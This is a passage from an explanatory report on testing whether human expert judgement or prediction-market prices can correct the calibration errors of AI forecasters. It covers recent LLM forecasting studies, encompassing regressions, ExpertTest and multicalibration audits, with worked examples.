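Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried the √3 correction on a newer system, GPT-5.1 with a news search. They used 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. This time the correction made the Brier score slightly worse, raising it from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

The result suggests that GPT-5.1's forecasts were less compressed than those of the 2025 system, though they may still have been hedged. If the best multiplier for GPT-5.1 were 1.2, for example, multiplying by √3 would overshoot and could do more harm than good. GPT-5.1's forecasts were also single forecasts instead of averages of ten, which fits the idea that averaging caused some of the earlier compression.

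*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports gains from Platt scaling on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers fitted the correction to the data instead of choosing it in advance.

| Forecaster | Correction | Brier score before | Brier score after | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, average of ten forecasts | Fixed, √3 | 0.1140 | 0.1076 | Alur and colleagues |
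| Claude Sonnet 4 | Fitted | 0.146 | 0.129 | *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Fitted | 0.157 | 0.139 | *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* |
| GPT-5.1 with news search | Fixed, √3 | 0.1517 | 0.1542 | Yuan and colleagues |

(The questions differed, so only the change within each row means anything.)

The models in the two middle rows must have leaned too far towards either "yes" or "no", as well as hedging. The correction raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, and Llama's from 77.7% to 82.9%. Correcting for hedging alone couldn't have done this, because pushing forecasts away from 50% never moves one across 50%, so it can't change how often the AI favours the right answer.

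Models without special training can be much further off. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compares seven models, three of which the researchers had trained for the task. Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of the four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of the trained models by at most 0.007. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 0.200 after the correction. If it improved as much as the other untrained models, it scored about 0.28 or worse beforehand, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. To score that badly, the model must have been overconfident, biased towards one answer, or both, because a forecast that is too cautious but on the right side of 50% still beats answering 50%.

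The direction can also depend on the type of question. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. A single multiplier would improve the forecasts for one source and worsen them for the other, so the researchers adjusted each source's forecasts separately.

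LLM forecasts in 2026 still had errors that people could predict, but people could no longer safely assume that the forecasts would be too close to 50%. Anyone who learned that rule from the 2025 system and applied it to GPT-5.1 would have made the forecasts worse. A rule about an AI's errors needs to be retested whenever the model or the type of question changes.

Yuan and colleagues also studied an error that people can detect without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose an AI gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of not winning. Exactly one of these will happen, so the two residuals must add up to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. A person who says "too high" to both will gain an average of 0.1 per estimate, whether or not the candidate wins. For GPT-5.1, the squared gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 1 averaged about 0.047, or a typical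 gap of around 20 percentage points.

People can know that two forecasts conflict without knowing which one to change. Simply moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A second model trained to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on the related questions and reconcile its answers improved the score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning. Much of the useful information was therefore in GPT-5.1's written reasoning, which human experts could also read.

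### Predicting where an AI errs

Most research on whether people can anticipate an AI's errors has tested whether they can predict where the errors will occur, rather than their direction. In the notation used here, predicting where means identifying cases in which the average of (Y − p)² is larger than in others, while predicting direction means identifying cases in which the average of Y − p differs from zero.

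Someone can predict how large an AI's errors will be without being able to predict their direction. Everyone knows that a 50% forecast for a coin toss will miss by more than a 99.99% forecast for tomorrow's sunrise, but nobody can improve the coin forecast. Knowing where an AI is unreliable helps people decide when to get a second opinion, but it doesn't refute a claim that the AI is efficient.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, was an early study of what people expect from LLMs. They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people changed their beliefs about how an LLM would do on one question after seeing it get another right or wrong. People generalized in consistent ways, much as they might about another person, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes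 had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

People can learn to predict a model's errors more accurately. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) showed 20 participants 20 multiple-choice questions and asked whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, to answer each one. They then taught the participants descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked about the same 20 questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at anticipating the model's failures (p = 0.0009), and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

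The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, because the researchers had trouble getting careful answers from paid online workers. Those without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others.

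The teaching also made participants worse on some subjects. Their accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about general facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. They seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. This is a good reason to test an expert's rule separately from her answers, since the rule may be sound even if she misapplies it, and someone else may apply it better.

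An earlier study had taught people about the same model and found no benefit, but it measured how many questions the person and the AI got right together. As Stringham and colleagues point out, a person can know that the AI will probably fail and still be unable to answer the question herself. Similarly, in the direction test, an expert may know that an estimate is too low without being able to produce a better one from scratch.

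Broad weaknesses may become harder to find as models improve. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for skills on which a model failed at least a third of the time. They found five such skills for GPT-3.5-turbo, covering 38% of its errors, and one for the later GPT-4o, covering 11%.

### Experts who know what they can't predict

In a larger study, *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested 15 AI models and working scientists on 405 questions about the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. They took the questions from papers published after March 2025, so that the models could not have learned the answers in training, and they turned off web search. The newest models were from late 2025. Each question was matched to experts in its subfield.

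The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and the experts about 20%. Both the experts and the models also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they rated 1 to about 80% on those they rated 5. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% whatever rating they gave.

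The models also did better on the questions that the experts considered feasible to answer than on those they considered infeasible. The experts' ratings were therefore a better guide to where the models would fail than the models' own judgments, even though the experts were no more accurate overall. But at most about a quarter of the questions can have had the top rating, because otherwise the experts' overall accuracy would have been above 20%. For most of the questions, a laboratory would mainly learn from the ratings that it should run the experiment.

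Sehwag and colleagues' results are evidence about where the models fail, but they don't test efficiency as defined here. The experts rated the questions, not the models' answers, and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question has no direction.

The data in *SciPredict* do contain something close to a directional error, though. An AI's confidence in its answer is itself an estimate of whether the answer is right. Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the AI's stated probability of being right. If an AI says it is 80% sure of answers that are right 20% of the time, a person who says "too high" will score +0.6 on average. The models in *SciPredict* often rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on questions where only about 20% of their answers were right. Those ratings were not probabilities, so nobody can compute exact residuals from them. With probabilities,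 an expert could have said that the models were overconfident and on which questions they were most overconfident.

The numerical questions, which make up 28% of the set, would allow a more direct test. One is how much a treatment improved the healing of rats' tendons on a standard scale, and the accepted answer is between 4 and 6 points. The researchers recorded only whether each prediction fell within the accepted range. They could instead show a specialist in tendon repair the model's number, ask her whether it was too high or too low, and compare her answer with the published result.

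## Testing whether expert judgement adds information

Experts can reveal predictable errors in an AI's estimates without seeing those estimates. If an expert records her judgement of each case, h, testers can check whether h helps to predict the outcome once they know the AI's estimate, p. Hospitals and forecasting platforms often have years of such judgements on file, so they may be able to run this test without collecting new data.

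### The encompassing regression

For yes-or-no events, testers can fit this equation to past cases:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b·logit(p) + c·logit(h)

Here logit(x) means the log odds of x. Without the last term, the equation is the one used for Platt scaling.

- *a* shifts all the AI's estimates up or down.
- *b* is the weight on the AI's estimate, and it works as in Platt scaling. But here it can also be below 1 because the expert's judgement already covers part of what the AI knows.
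- *c* is the weight on the expert's judgement. If it is positive, the AI's estimates would improve by moving towards hers. If it is negative, they would improve by moving away, perhaps because the AI learned from experts like her and copied them too closely.

The AI's estimate *encompasses* the expert's if c = 0, meaning that her judgement has no weight in the best combination of the two. Efficiency relative to this expert also requires a = 0 and b = 1. An AI with c = 0 and b = 1.7 encompasses the expert, but anyone could still improve its forecasts by recalibrating them.

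Suppose an AI and a planning officer both estimate the chance that a town council will approve each of 90 applications.

| AI's estimate | Officer's estimate | Applications | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 27 | 24 | 89% |
| 80% | 20% | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| 20% | 80% | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 20% | 20% | 27 | 3 | 11% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since the council approved 36 of the 45 applications that it rated at 80% and 9 of the 45 that it rated at 20%. The officer is badly overconfident. The council approved two thirds of the applications she rated at 80% and one third of those she rated at 20%.

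But among the applications that the AI rated at 80%, the odds of approval were 8 to 1 when the officer also said 80% and 2 to 1 when she said 20%. So the odds were four times as high when she was optimistic, whereas her estimates implied that they would be 16 times as high (4 to 1 against 1 to 4). Since 4 is the square root of 16, c = 0.5. With the officer's estimate held fixed, the odds of approval were 16 times as high when the AI's estimate was 80% as when it was 20%, which matches the AI's own odds, so b = 1, and a = 0. The AI is therefore not efficient relative to the officer. With 90 applications, the standard error of c is about 0.2, so this would be reasonably good evidence of inefficiency but would leave the size of c very uncertain.

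| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Officer alone | 0.240 |
| Equal average of the two | 0.164 |
| AI alone | 0.160 |
| 78% AI, 22% officer (the best fixed weights) | 0.153 |
| Regression | 0.148 |

The regression does better than any weighted average because averaging leaves the forecast too close to 50%, as it did with the three analysts. When the AI and the officer both give a probability of 80%, any weighted average is also 80%, but the council approves 89% of these applications.

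For a numerical outcome, the equation becomes Y = a + b·p + c·h + error. At the hotel, where the AI knew one part of the revenue and the manager knew the other, b and c would both be 1.

An expert who answers 0% or 100% has infinite log odds, so the testers must choose a cap, such as 1% and 99%, before they see the outcomes. If the expert saw p before she answered, h will usually be close to p, and it may be impossible to estimate b and c separately. A single c is an average over all the cases, so an officer who knows a lot about shopfronts but is misguided about house extensions could end up with c = 0, even though the AI should listen to her about shopfronts.

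### Why a failed average proves little

Researchers often combine human and AI judgements by taking a simple average. If the average does no better than the AI alone, they may conclude that the people had nothing to add. That conclusion would be wrong for the planning officer, as it was for the hotel manager.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) is a case where this mistake is easy to make. It describes a business forecasting tournament in which LLMs and managers predicted which live projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, would do best. Three investors with MBA training also ranked the projects, under supervision and without any technology. Nobody knew the outcomes yet, so the LLMs could not have learned them in training. The leading LLMs did substantially better than the managers, who had the same information about each project.

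Suppose someone then takes an equal average of the managers' predictions and the best LLM's, and it does worse than the LLM alone. The managers' predictions could still add information. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated and average zero, an equal average does worse than the AI alone whenever the human's mean squared error is more than three times the AI's. If it is four times the AI's, the equal average has a mean squared error 25% higher than the AI's, but giving the human a fifth of the weight makes it 20% lower than the AI's.

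Errors are usually correlated, because the AI and the human tend to miss the same surprising outcomes. The human should still get some positive weight if the correlation between their errors is less than the ratio of the AI's typical error to the human's. For example, a manager whose typical error is twice the AI's can still help if the correlation is below 0.5. So the failure of an equal average mostly shows that equal weights were wrong, which was already likely because the managers were much less accurate than the AI. To find out whether the managers added information, the researchers would need to estimate the weight.

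Everyone in the tournament had access to the same information about the projects, so a positive weight on the managers' judgement would come from their experience or from a better reading of the project pages.

### ExpertTest

The regression assumes that log odds combine linearly. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) propose ExpertTest, which avoids this assumption. The test finds pairs of cases that look the same in the recorded data and checks whether the expert could tell them apart.

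Let X be the recorded information about a case, such as the inputs to an algorithm, let h be the expert's judgement, and let Y be the outcome. The null hypothesis is that h adds no information about Y once we know X, meaning that Y and h are independent given X.

1. Choose a number of pairs, L, and match up the cases whose recorded information is most alike, using each case only once.
2. Compute the expert's loss on these cases, for example the number of wrong decisions.
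3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the expert's two judgements, so that each case gets the judgement she made about the other.
4. Compute the loss again, and repeat the coin tosses many times, say K = 1,000.
5. Count how often the swapped judgements did better than the real ones, breaking ties at random. This share is the p-value.

Suppose two patients have identical records, and the doctor admitted one and sent the other home. If the null hypothesis is true, she could just as easily have done the reverse, so swapping the two decisions makes no difference on average. Her real decisions are then like one more random draw alongside the 1,000 swapped versions, and they will rank among the best 5% only about 5% of the time. If her real decisions beat nearly all the swapped versions, she probably knew something about the patients that wasn't in the records.

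With yes-or-no decisions, a swap changes the loss only if the two patients had different outcomes and the doctor treated them differently. Such a swap either creates or removes both one wrong admission and one wrong discharge. The p-value is therefore the same whether a missed case counts as much as an unnecessary admission or a hundred times more. This is very useful when testing doctors, who deliberately admit many patients to avoid missing a few.

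### When the pairs don't match

If the cases in each pair are identical in X, the chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen significance level plus 1/(K + 1). If they differ, the expert may have treated them differently because of a difference visible in X. Alur and colleagues prove a bound for this case that adds a penalty for mismatched pairs. The penalty depends on how far the fair odds of a swap are from 50–50 in the worst pair, and it grows with the number of pairs.

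The bound on the false-alarm rate can rise substantially even when the matches are good. If the right probability of a swap is 50.1% instead of 50% in the worst pair, the bound rises by up to 10 percentage points with 100 pairs and 39 points with 500. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but it can also be very high. In one simulation, Alur and colleagues gave the expert no private information and described each case by three numbers. When they paired all 500 cases, the test wrongly detected expertise every time.

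Testers can limit the test to the closest pairs, but with fewer pairs they are less likely to detect real expertise. In another simulation, the two cases in each pair matched exactly, and the expert had a 70% chance of telling them apart correctly. The test detected her skill about half the time with 20 pairs and about 80% of the time with 40.

Good matches become scarce as the number of features grows. With three features, halving the distance between matched cases takes roughly eight times as much data. With nine features it takes about 500 times as much, and an AI that reads a scan or searches the news has far more than nine. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not scale to such inputs. They suggest instead training one model on X and another on both X and h, then comparing the two on new cases, although this doesn't usually give such a simple p-value.

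### The emergency-room study

Alur and colleagues tried ExpertTest on 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut between 2014 and 2018. Emergency physicians decided whether to admit each patient. The researchers treated each decision to admit as a forecast that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to the hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had one of these outcomes.

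The physicians were compared with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a clinical rule from 2000 that adds up points for nine characteristics such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. A nurse can work out the score on paper, so this was not a comparison with a modern AI.

| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of serious cases admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% |
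| Admit if the score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The most accurate threshold was right 79% of the time, against 55% for the physicians. But it would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed hospital care, so the gap is weak evidence of which method assessed patients better. The threshold of 1 is a fairer comparison because it admitted nearly as many of the serious cases as the physicians did. It was right 60% of the time.

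ExpertTest nevertheless found that the physicians' decisions reflected information missing from the score. Among 500 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair would have raised the loss in 21 pairs and lowered it in 2. The other 477 pairs were uninformative because the two patients had the same outcome or the physicians made the same decision about both. If the physicians had been unable to tell the patients apart, a split at least this lopsided in their favour would occur about once in 30,000 tries. With 1,000 such pairs, the split was 42 to 2.

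There is strong evidence that the physicians had extra information, but that information prevented few mistakes. Randomly shuffling their decisions within the 500 pairs would have added, on average, only 19 mistakes per 1,000 patients. Because the physicians admitted nearly everyone, they rarely had a chance to show that they could tell similar patients apart.

Alur and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have known, for example, which patients took blood-thinning medication. It makes severe bleeding more likely, but the score ignores it and a patient's record may not mention it. Alternatively, the physicians may just have benefited from the score's crude bands, because two patients with the same points for haemoglobin can have different readings. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the original measurements. They could no longer find identical patients, but the closest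 500 pairs were very similar. The split was 23 to 3, so the bands probably don't explain the result.

A more serious worry is that the outcome data may be biased in the physicians' favour. A patient who is in a hospital bed may be more likely to get a procedure, which would make the decision to admit look right. If a patient went home and later turned up at a hospital outside the system, the data would wrongly count the discharge as a success. The researchers point out that a separate specialist usually decided on the procedure and that their hospitals dominate the region, which should limit these biases. ExpertTest assumes that the expert's judgement does not affect the outcome.

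### What to hold fixed

Alur and colleagues matched patients on all nine inputs to the score in their main test, and on the score alone in an appendix. The two versions test different things, and the difference is very important for testing efficiency.

Matching on all the AI's inputs detects only information that the expert has and the AI lacks. Suppose an AI sees each patient's age and blood pressure but gives too little weight to age, while a physician with the same two facts weighs them correctly. If we match patients on both age and blood pressure, her judgements about the two patients in a pair will differ only by chance, so swapping them won't make them less accurate on average. The test finds nothing, although she could easily improve the AI's estimates.

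If we match the patients on the AI's prediction instead, a pair might consist of a man of 80 and a man of 30, both of whom the AI gives a 20% risk. The physician says the older man is in more danger. She is usually right about such pairs, so swapping her judgements raises the loss and the test detects her skill. It would also detect private information, such as something the patient told her.

Efficiency is a claim about the AI's estimates, so a test of it should condition on p, as the encompassing regression does. If the AI fails the test, also conditioning on all the inputs can help explain why.

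| Does h add information given all the AI's inputs? | Does h add information given p? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The expert has nothing to add that the test can detect |
| No | Yes | The expert uses the shared inputs better than the AI |
| Yes | Yes | The expert has private information, and may also use the shared inputs better |

A developer can respond to the middle result by retraining the AI on the same data, while private information has to be collected before any model can use it. (A later section covers how to give the AI and the experts the same evidence.)

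Matching on p also avoids most of the difficulty of matching on many features, because p is a single number however many inputs the AI has. But ExpertTest still checks only whether the expert adds information, which corresponds to testing c = 0 in the regression. An AI that assigns a probability of 90% to events that happen 70% of the time could pass, so testers need to check calibration separately.

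In the emergency-room study, matching on the score gave almost the same result as matching on its inputs. Among 500 pairs with equal scores, 21 swaps would have raised the loss and 3 would have lowered it. This suggests that the physicians' advantage came mostly from facts the score doesn't include, rather than from a better way of combining its nine inputs, although the counts are too small to be sure.

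### Combining AI forecasts with market prices

For AI forecasters, the most commonly available human judgement is the price in a prediction market, where 70 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies a probability of about 70%. If we use the price as h, a positive weight on it shows that the AI is not efficient relative to the traders. We can also test whether combining the AI's forecast with the price improves accuracy over the price alone. In that test, a positive weight on the AI's forecast shows that the market is not efficient relative to the AI. Both can be true at once, and it isn't always clear from reports of successful blends which one was shown.

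Tao, Li and Fan (2026) give a recent example in *FORECASTGYM*. Starting on 14 September 2026, they recorded what four search services returned for 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, an American exchange. Once the outcomes were known, four LLMs released before the questions opened made forecasts from these saved results, without seeing the market prices. The researchers then combined the models' average forecast with the market price for the 144 questions that had settled.

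| Forecast | Brier score, last forecast per question | Brier score, all forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four models | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 | 0.205 |
| 20% models, 80% market | 0.179 | 0.200 |
| Market alone | 0.176 | 0.199 |

As explained above, the failure of the equal blend proves little by itself. The 20% blend is more informative. Because the Brier score of a blend is a quadratic function of the weight, we can also use three of the scores to work out the score at any weight. For the last forecasts, the score is lowest when the models' weight is about −0.1, and no positive weight does better than the market alone. For all forecasts together, the best weight is about zero.

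These results count heavily against the models' efficiency relative to the traders, since the best blend gives the models no weight. They give no evidence against the market's efficiency relative to the models. Tao and colleagues don't report margins of error for the blends, so the best weight on the models could still be modestly positive. A calibration check would not have revealed the problem, because the models' average was as well calibrated as the market. But the average did only about half as well as the market at giving different probabilities to questions that turned out differently.

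The traders could use anything they knew, while the models had only the saved search results. To see how much this mattered, Tao and colleagues took the 111 forecasts where the models trailed the market most and asked an LLM with access to the outcomes what fact would have helped. The LLM attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information missing from the search results as to information that the models misread. In one case, the highest estimate of a new album's first-week sales in the search results was 46,000. The market price implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000.

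But some errors were failures to use shared evidence. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, yet three gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, when the market price was 6%. The division between the two kinds of error is rough, because a judge who knows the outcome can easily find a fact that seems decisive.

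Tao and colleagues also gave one of the models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the market price. Its forecast moved about halfway to the market's. This improved its Brier score by 0.018 but left it 0.010 worse than the market's, so the model still gave too much weight to its original forecast.

### A blend that beat the market

The AIA Forecaster did better against market prices. Alur and colleagues tested it on 322 markets about politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. They looked for the best weighted average of the AI's forecast and the price, using non-negative weights that added up to 1.

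| Question set | AI's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Blend's Brier score | Weight on the AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 markets, 1,610 forecasts | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| 76 ForecastBench questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |

Each blend was scored on questions not used to fit its weights. In the first row, the AI was less accurate than the market but still got a third of the weight, and the blend beat both. This is evidence that the market was not efficient relative to the AI. The market's two-thirds share is evidence that the AI was not efficient relative to the traders either.

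The amount of disagreement between the AI and the market explains the contrast with ForecastGym. As shown earlier, a less accurate forecast deserves weight if it trails by less than the mean squared disagreement between the two forecasts. In ForecastGym, the models' last forecasts trailed the market by 0.043, and the disagreement was about 0.034. The AIA Forecaster trailed by 0.015, and the reported weights imply a disagreement of about 0.045. The studies used different AI systems and different kinds of questions, so the contrast doesn't show that markets have become harder to improve since 2025.

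However, the weight of 0.33 doesn't by itself show that the AI added information. Suppose a market is overconfident and prices events at 90% when they happen 70% of the time. Averaging the price with a forecaster who says 50% to everything gives exactly 70%, which is more accurate than the price even though the forecaster has no information. The encompassing regression avoids this problem because it can correct the overconfidence through b, and the log odds of 50% are zero, so the ignorant forecaster contributes nothing. Alur and colleagues' method has no such correction. The AI may well have added information to the prices, but some of its weight could have come from making them less extreme.

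The AI may also have seen a few of the answers, because the questions were about past events. The researchers estimate that about 1.65% of its search results contained information from after the forecast date. In a separate test on markets that were still open, where the AI could not have seen the answers, it scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111. But only 64 of those markets had closed by the time of scoring, too few to tell whether the AI or the market was more accurate.

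In the second row, the AI got most of the weight, and the blend did slightly worse than the AI alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added no information to the AI's forecast. That conclusion is too strong for 76 questions, because the interval for the price's weight runs from 0 to 0.58. The blend may have done worse only because a weight is hard to estimate from so few questions.

The AI had probably also seen the price. Elsewhere in the report, the system scores 0.085 on these questions without the price and 0.075 with it, and the table uses the 0.075 score. If the AI had seen the price, the low weight means that it had already taken in most of the information the price contained, and the traders may still have known something useful. That is modest evidence that the AI is efficient relative to the traders, but only for a version of the AI that sees their price first.

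### Where the AI might deserve more weight

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten LLMs with the prices of 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life. It also averaged the forecasts of pairs of LLMs, but didn't blend any LLM's forecasts with the price. The best pair, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi-k2.5, had a Brier score 4% higher than the market's, compared with 7% for Claude alone. This suggests that Claude was not efficient relative to Kimi, but it doesn't show whether either could improve the price.

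The individual scores are more useful here. All ten models were less accurate than the market overall, so none was efficient relative to the traders. But very early in a market's life, four were more accurate than the market price, and Claude's Brier score was 17% lower than the market's. Claude also did 30% better than the market when the price was between 40% and 60%. Since an efficient forecast can't have a higher squared error than the forecast it's compared with, these results suggest that the market was not efficient relative to Claude in these cases.

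Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and the best of ten models will look good in some groups of questions by luck. Leaked answers are another concern, because the questions were about past events and the models searched the web with a date filter. Tao and colleagues tested such filters on 60 settled questions and found that the search results still almost revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of them, depending on the search service. Leaks from search can't explain everything in *TimeSeek*, though, because GPT-5.2 beat the early prices by more without web search than with it.

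When Claude disagreed with the market by more than 20 percentage points, Claude was right 81% of the time if the price was near 50%, but only 20% of the time if the price was below 10% or above 90%. If this pattern is real, a regression that gave Claude the same weight at every price could find that its forecasts added little, even though traders would have benefited from using them on the most uncertain questions.

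## Learning to predict the AI's errors and when to defer

Testers can also train a model to predict the AI's errors. They fit it to the residuals, Y − p, on past cases and check whether its predictions improve the AI's estimates on new ones. The encompassing regression is a simple, related method. A richer model can use everything on record about a case, so it could learn, for example, that a planning officer's opinion helps correct the AI's estimates for shopfronts but not for house extensions.

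### Fitting a model to the residuals

Let x stand for the recorded features of a case, such as the date, the place and the AI's other inputs.

1. The testers collect past cases for which they have x, p, h and Y, and hold some of them back.
2. On the remaining cases, they fit a function f(x, p, h) that predicts Y − p. They can use any method, from linear regression to a neural network.
3. On the held-back cases, they change each estimate from p to p + f.
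4. They compare the loss before and after the change.

Adding f to p lowers the mean squared error by the average of 2f·(Y − p) − f², the same formula that scores an expert's suggested corrections. If f has only learned chance patterns, the first term averages about zero on new cases and the f² term increases the error. A flexible f will nearly always seem to help on the cases used to fit it, so only held-back cases can test whether it does.

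Testers should fit the model with and without h. Suppose a council uses an AI to forecast how many days each road repair will take. Its forecasts run 2 days short in winter and 2 days long in summer. Buried cables add a day to the residual, and their absence subtracts one. The date is on record, but only the foreman knows about the cables. He rates each job from 1 (summer, no cables) to 4 (winter, cables). The four kinds of job are equally common, and the rest of the error is unpredictable, with a variance of 4.

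| Information used to correct the forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Date | 5 |
| Foreman's rating | 4 |
| Date and foreman's rating | 4 |

The foreman's rating removes 5 units of error, so the AI is far from efficient relative to him. But the date alone removes 4 units, and the developer could achieve the same reduction by retraining the AI on the council's own records. Only the remaining unit depends on something the foreman knows that isn't in the records.

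A correction that works on unseen cases shows that the AI has exploitable errors relative to people who have the fitted model. It doesn't show that the foreman could have corrected the forecasts himself, since he only supplied a number from 1 to 4 and the model worked out how many days each rating was worth. (A later section discusses whether a person with software counts as a human comparator.)

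A failed correction is weaker evidence than a successful one. With 200 past cases and 20 features that have nothing to do with the error, a linear regression will make the loss roughly 10% worse on new cases. That could easily hide a 5% improvement from a foreman's knowledge. The correction may also fail because it uses the wrong kind of model. If cables delay deep repairs but speed up shallow ones, a model that only adds up the effects of cables and depth will miss the pattern.

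### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, turn this search for errors into a requirement on the AI. Choose a class C of possible corrections and a tolerance α. The AI is *multiaccurate* if

|E[(Y − p)·c]| ≤ α for every c in C.

In other words, no correction in C predicts the residual by more than the tolerance. The earlier definition of efficiency is the special case where α is 0 and C contains every correction the experts could supply.

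The tolerance matters most for small groups. If c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the average of (Y − p)·c is the group's average residual times its share of all cases. An α of 0.01 therefore allows an average error of 10 percentage points in a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, and an error of any size in a group that makes up a hundredth. KataGo's misjudged rings would have been well within the tolerance because they make up such a small share of positions.

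Multicalibration is stricter than multiaccuracy because it applies the requirement separately at each level of the AI's estimate. Suppose an AI gives half of its patients over eighty a 20% risk and the other half 80%, when the true figures are 30% and 70%. Its residuals average zero over the whole age group, so it passes the multiaccuracy test for that group, but it fails the multicalibration test because the low estimates are 10 points too low and the high ones 10 points too high. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) shows that, for any collection of large groups, there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than a description of the groups. So a developer can reasonably be expected to avoid predictable errors in large, easily described groups.

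To audit an AI, Kim and colleagues use a learning algorithm to search a small sample of cases with known outcomes for a function that tracks the residual, the difference between the AI's estimate and the outcome. The AI fails the audit if the function tracks the residual by more than a tolerance, α, across the wider population. Their program then corrects the AI's estimates, draws a fresh sample and searches again, until it finds no function that exceeds α. In tests on face photographs, medical diagnoses and incomes, this improved accuracy for minority groups, even though the program had no labels such as race or gender.

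How well the audit works depends on the information the auditor is given. On the photographs, it worked better with a separate network's learned description of the images than with the AI's own internal description, perhaps because the AI's description left out some of what the AI had overlooked. The audit also depends on how many patterns the auditor can fit. Ideally C would contain every possible test, but Kim and colleagues point out that passing it would then require learning every outcome exactly, which is impossible from a small sample. An auditor that can fit almost anything will also start reporting noise as error.

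### Corrections that people could make

If C contains only functions of the AI's recorded inputs, an audit is weak evidence about whether people could correct the AI. The AI might fail because a neural network found a pattern in 40 blood measurements that no doctor could have noticed, or pass even though any nurse who had spoken to the patients could have corrected it.

The result applies to a group of experts only if C contains the corrections those experts could make. These include functions of their recorded judgements, both alone and combined with p, because an expert's judgement may help only when the AI is unsure. C should also include simple combinations of h with x, such as "follow the officer on shopfronts", and any rules the experts wrote down beforehand, such as the radiologist's rule about old scars. Any confidence levels the experts gave with their answers belong in C too.

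*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) studies how seeing an AI's confidence helps people make decisions. If the AI's confidence is multicalibrated with respect to the person's own, the person can make the best decisions by acting rationally on both. Without a condition like this, that may be impossible. In data from four tasks, people seemed to decide better with AI systems that came closer to meeting the condition, although four tasks are too few to rule out that other differences explain the result.

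### Cases that the algorithms can't tell apart

Experts are most useful on cases that they can tell apart but the algorithm can't. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, give a method for finding such cases. ExpertTest pairs cases with similar records, whereas this method looks for groups in which no algorithm in a chosen class F can predict the outcome Y. Formally, a group is *α-indistinguishable* if the absolute covariance between f(x) and Y within it is at most α for every f in F. The method divides all the cases into such groups and fits a line in each that predicts Y from the expert's judgement.

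Within each group, the line has a lower squared error than any algorithm in F by at least 4·Cov(Y, h)² − 2α. Since no algorithm in F can predict much within the group, none can beat a constant forecast of the group's average by more than 2α. The line beats that constant forecast by Cov(Y, h)²/Var(h), which is at least 4·Cov(Y, h)² because a judgement between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4.

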